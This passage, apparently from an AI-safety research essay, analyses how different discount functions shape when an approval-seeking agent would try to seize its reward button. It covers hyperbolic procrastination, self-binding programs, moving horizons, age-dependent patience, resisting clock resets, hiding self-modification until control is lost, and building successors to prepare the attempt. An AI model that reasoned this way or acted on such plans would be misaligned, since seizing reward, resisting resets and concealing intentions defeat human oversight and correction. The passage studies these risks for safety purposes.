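The agent's best plan is to start its attempt to seize the button in 80 steps. But when those 80 steps have passed, it weighs the future as before, so the best plan is again to start in 80 steps. It therefore cooperates forever while always planning to seize the button. Unlike the undiscounted agent that waits for better odds, its chance of success stays at one half however long it waits. It delays because a hundred steps without approval matter less to it when they are further away.

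Strotz describes two ways for people to deal with such a conflict once they notice it. They can bind their later selves, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or they can choose the best plan among those they will follow. An agent that can't bind itself will see that starting at once is worth only 0.005 at every step. No later self will start, so the agent may as well give up the plan.

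An agent that can bind itself might launch a program that it can't stop and that starts the attempt 80 steps later. The program would also have to control the whole preparation, because an agent free to drop out would return to earning approval unless fewer than four steps of preparation remained.

In this example the agent has little reason to bind itself. Binding raises its value by 0.0015, equivalent to 0.003 of an immediate press, or about 3 per cent of the approval it gets in one step. In general, the gain is (√q − √p)²/d when q is greater than p, so it is larger for quicker attempts. If preparation took only 10 steps, the agent would give up about 30 per cent of a step's approval to bind itself. Its procrastination is therefore a weak safeguard if it can bind itself by giving up little approval.

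### A horizon that moves with the agent

An agent that adds up its next m rewards and ignores the rest can also change its mind, because the sum includes a new reward at each step. Suppose that m = 130 and the agent can start an attempt only at step 50, with p, q and d as before. At step 1 it counts rewards through step 130. If it made the attempt, it would lose 81 steps of approval by then and gain nothing before step 150, so it plans to refuse.

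At step 50 the agent looks ahead to step 179. The attempt now offers an even chance of 30 presses, worth 15 on average, while cooperation is worth 13, so the agent tries to seize the button. Anyone who had inspected its plan at step 1 would have found no intention to do this, because the agent did not yet have one.

A moving horizon can also make an agent delay forever. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version of Hutter's example of a single reward that grows while the agent waits. In this version, the reward is worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and so on. An agent that looks only two steps ahead always sees a slightly larger reward at the next step, so it never takes the reward. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter say that it seems to cause serious trouble only rarely,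 presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

A fixed last step avoids the inconsistency. An agent that cares only about its rewards up to step 200 has a horizon that shrinks as it ages, but its later self agrees with every plan its earlier self made. If it can start an attempt at step 1, seizing is worth 50 and cooperation 20. If its first opportunity comes at step 100, seizing is worth 0.5 and cooperation 10.1, so the agent becomes safer with age.

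### What consistency requires

Lattimore and Hutter give a test for time consistency that covers all these cases. They let the agent use a different list of weights at each step, with one weight for each present and future reward. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later list equals the first list's weights for the remaining steps, multiplied by a positive constant.

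If one list of weights is a multiple of the other, the same plan is best under both, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which plan is best. If the two lists disagree about the ratio between the weights of two future steps, one can choose a reward for each step so that the agent prefers the earlier reward under one list and the later reward under the other, and an agent offered that choice will change its mind.

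Strotz's result follows from this test. If weights depend only on delay, the list used at step 2 is the first list moved one step later. To pass the test, it must also be a multiple of the first list, so each weight is the same multiple of the one before.

Small departures from the rule do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose by later changing its mind, measured by how it weighs reward at the start. The limit depends on how much the lists at different steps differ. Therefore, neither rounding errors in γ nor cutting off a geometric sum at a great enough depth can cause wild reversals.

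An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat each of its later selves as a separate player in a game. In one example, the agent can take a reward of 4 immediately, or take 1 and leave the next choice to its later self. That self can take 3 at once, or 1 followed by 3. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so the immediate 4 is worth 8 to it and the sequence 1, 1, 3 is worth 9. But the second self gives the last two steps weights of 3 and 1, so it would take the 3 at once. That outcome is worth only 5 to the first self, which therefore takes the 4.

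An agent with a button could reason in the same way and seize it earlier than it would like, because it expects its later self to miss the opportunity. Inconsistency can therefore hasten an attempt as well as delay it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under their assumptions, there is always a plan that no single self wants to deviate from, but there may be more than one. The agent that looks two steps ahead collects a reward of 1/2 under one such plan and 2/3 under another.

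### Growing more patient with age

Under the general test, an agent's patience can change without conflict between its earlier and later selves, as long as the weight of a reward depends on the step at which it arrives, not on how far away that step is. Leike uses this kind of discounting.

Hutter considers the weight 1/(k(k + 1)) for the reward at step k. The weights from step k onwards sum to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards sum to half as much. The agent's effective horizon therefore equals its age. At step 10 it looks about 10 steps ahead, and at step 1,000 about 1,000. Hutter finds this appealing because the designer doesn't have to fix a time scale in advance. He adds that people aged k years usually seem to plan no more than about k years ahead.

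Suppose such an agent can start an attempt at any age. The table gives its values at four ages, scaled so that full reward from that age onward is worth 1.

| Age | Start now | Never start | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.138 |
| 50 | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.176 |
| 81 | 0.224 | 0.100 | 0.224 |

At age k, starting now is worth qk/(k + d), which exceeds p once k is greater than pd/(q − p) = 25. The best age to start is d/(√(q/p) − 1), or about 81. Between those ages, the agent would rather start immediately than never, but it prefers to collect more approval first.

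The agent already has this plan at age 1 and carries it out without changing its mind. Its weights at that step are identical to those of the hyperbolic agent that always plans to start in 80 steps. The two agents would make the same choices in any test at that step, and both would cooperate for the next 80. After that, this agent starts to seize the button, while the hyperbolic agent postpones it again. Predicting their behaviour therefore requires knowing both their current weights and how those weights will change.

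A long preparation protects people from this agent only for a time. If seizing the button took a million steps, the agent would start when it was about 809,000 steps old. It never starts if q is no greater than p.

Patience can also grow more slowly. Leike lists the weight e^(−√k)/√k, under which the effective horizon grows roughly with the square root of age. With the same p, q and d, the agent reaches an age of about 916 before starting now becomes better than never starting. Its effective horizon is then about 42 steps, almost the same as for the geometric discounter that is indifferent between seizing and cooperating.

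Resetting the agent's clock before age 81 would make the agent impatient again, but it would have a reason to prevent the reset. At age 80, its own plan is worth 0.222, while a life of repeated resets and continued approval is worth 0.1.

### An experiment with three discounts

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) compares geometric, hyperbolic and age-dependent discounting in a simulation. The agent, AIμ, is a variant of AIXI that knows its environment from the start, so differences in learning couldn't affect the results. It planned by sampling thousands of possible futures up to ten steps ahead.

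The agent chose between two actions at each of 200 steps. One paid 4 immediately. The other paid nothing until the agent had chosen it six times in a row, and then paid 1,000. An agent that always took the immediate reward earned 792 in total, and one that always worked for the large reward earned 33,000. The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

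The geometric discounter was always consistent. It took only the immediate reward at γ = 0.4 and below, and worked for the large reward at γ = 0.6 and above. At γ = 0.5 it switched between them, probably because the two rewards were worth almost the same and the sampling was imprecise.

The hyperbolic discounter used the weight 1/(1 + κt), and the researchers tried values of κ from 1 to 3. At κ = 1.8, it was inconsistent at all 200 steps. At each step, it planned to take the immediate reward once more and then work for the large one, but it never started that work and finished with a reward of 792. It behaved consistently at every other value tested, so hyperbolic discounting makes reversals possible but doesn't produce them in every environment.

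The age-dependent discounter, the planner described earlier, became willing to wait after about 100 steps. It earned 15,412 from 15 large rewards and 103 small ones. Lamont and colleagues detected no inconsistent action in its run, although its final behaviour was the opposite of its initial behaviour.

The parameter values in this experiment are hard to interpret. Lamont and colleagues report that the hyperbolic agent became more far-sighted as κ rose, but under their formula a higher κ means steeper discounting. Even at κ = 3, a reward six steps away keeps 1/19 of its value, so the large reward should be worth about 53, more than twice the undiscounted total of six immediate rewards. The agent should therefore have pursued it at every κ they tried. By the same reasoning, the age-dependent agent should have pursued it from the beginning. The program may have calculated the weights differently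 from the published formulas. The runs still show endless postponement and growing patience, but we can't tell from them which discounts would cause either one elsewhere.

### Whether an agent would change its own discounting

A sufficiently capable agent might be able to rewrite its own preferences, but a geometric discounter has no reason of its own to make itself more patient, because it would judge the change by its present γ. With p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and d = 100, an agent with γ = 0.95 cooperates. If it raised its γ to 0.99, its later self would seize the button, which would reduce its discounted reward by 1.94, measured at γ = 0.95. For the same reason, an agent with γ = 0.99 wouldn't choose to become impatient.

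An agent with time-inconsistent preferences, by contrast, can disagree with its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might well have such preferences. They point out that rationality, as economists define it, doesn't require geometric discounting, so an agent can rank its options completely and coherently at every moment and still be time-inconsistent. Paul Samuelson, who introduced geometric discounting in 1937, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary.

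Miller and Yampolskiy think preferences that emerge unpredictably from an AGI's code would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most possible discount functions are. This inference is weak, because training doesn't pick discount functions at random, and an agent trained without discounting may never start to discount. They also suggest that an AGI could inherit inconsistency from people. The hyperbolic curve that fitted GPT-4o's choices between payments is some evidence for this, though those choices were hypothetical.

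"Discounting and the Permanent Reward Source" compares an inconsistent agent's later selves to other agents whose behaviour it would like to influence. If the agent weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), it can change the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of steps since the change. Its later selves then give each reward the same weight that the earlier self gave it, so they no longer conflict.

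But the change also makes the agent more patient. As m grows, each further step of delay reduces the weight by a smaller fraction, as with Hutter's age-dependent weights. If the hyperbolic agent that keeps postponing its attempt changed its weights this way, it would start to seize the button 80 steps later. For that choice alone, the change is worth only 3 per cent of a step's approval, but it would also settle every other disagreement between the agent and its later selves.

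Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might leave its preferences as they are. Its designers may have made them impossible to edit, or it may want to hide its ability to edit them until people can no longer control it. It could also bind its later self in other ways, such as by giving that self less intelligence or information so that it has to rely on its predecessor's judgement.

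They urge designers to choose time-consistent preferences if they can, to make the AGI easier to align with human needs. This would prevent surprises from preference reversals, but it wouldn't be enough to stop an agent from seizing its button. The agent that seizes it at age 81 is time-consistent.

Other agents can also give a geometric discounter a reason to change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might alter its goals to make its promises or threats more credible, if others could at least partly observe those goals. Suppose people would run only an agent they could see was impatient. An agent with γ = 0.99 would then have a reason to lower its γ, since continued approval is worth 10 to it and being switched off is worth nothing. In some other bargain, an impatient agent might gain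 by becoming patient.

An agent that discounts only because it may be switched off, like the robot that may break down, can become more patient without changing its preferences. If its chance of being switched off falls from 5 to 1 per cent per step, it stops cooperating and seizes the button. Unlike an agent that actually prefers sooner reward, it has a reason to bring about the change that makes it more patient.

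### A successor that lives longer

An impatient agent could leave its own preferences alone and build another system to act for it. It would still discount whatever that successor brought it, so the successor's long life wouldn't be enough to make the plan attractive. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 could build a successor certain to secure it full reward, but the agent would receive no approval during construction. If construction took 50 steps, the agent would lose approval worth 1.85 and gain reward worth 1.38, so it would refuse. If construction took 10 steps, it would lose 0.80 and gain 10.8, so it would build the successor.

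A successor is more useful for doing the preparation, because the agent can keep earning approval while the successor spends 100 steps getting ready to seize the button. As in the earlier case of free preparation, impatience no longer stops the agent if q is greater than p. At γ = 0.95, with the usual p and q, the attempt is worth about 0.047 to the agent, so it would build the successor if that meant giving up less than about half a step's approval. This could be possible if copying takes few resources.

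The agent would have no reason to make its successor more patient than itself, since a patient successor might sacrifice the agent's immediate reward for later gains. But it would also have little reason to prevent the successor from being more patient if that took time. Suppose a careful design takes one step longer than a careless one, and the careless successor will end all the agent's approval from some later step on. At γ = 0.95, the agent prefers the careless design if the loss begins more than 58 steps later, because the total loss is then worth less to it than one step of approval now.
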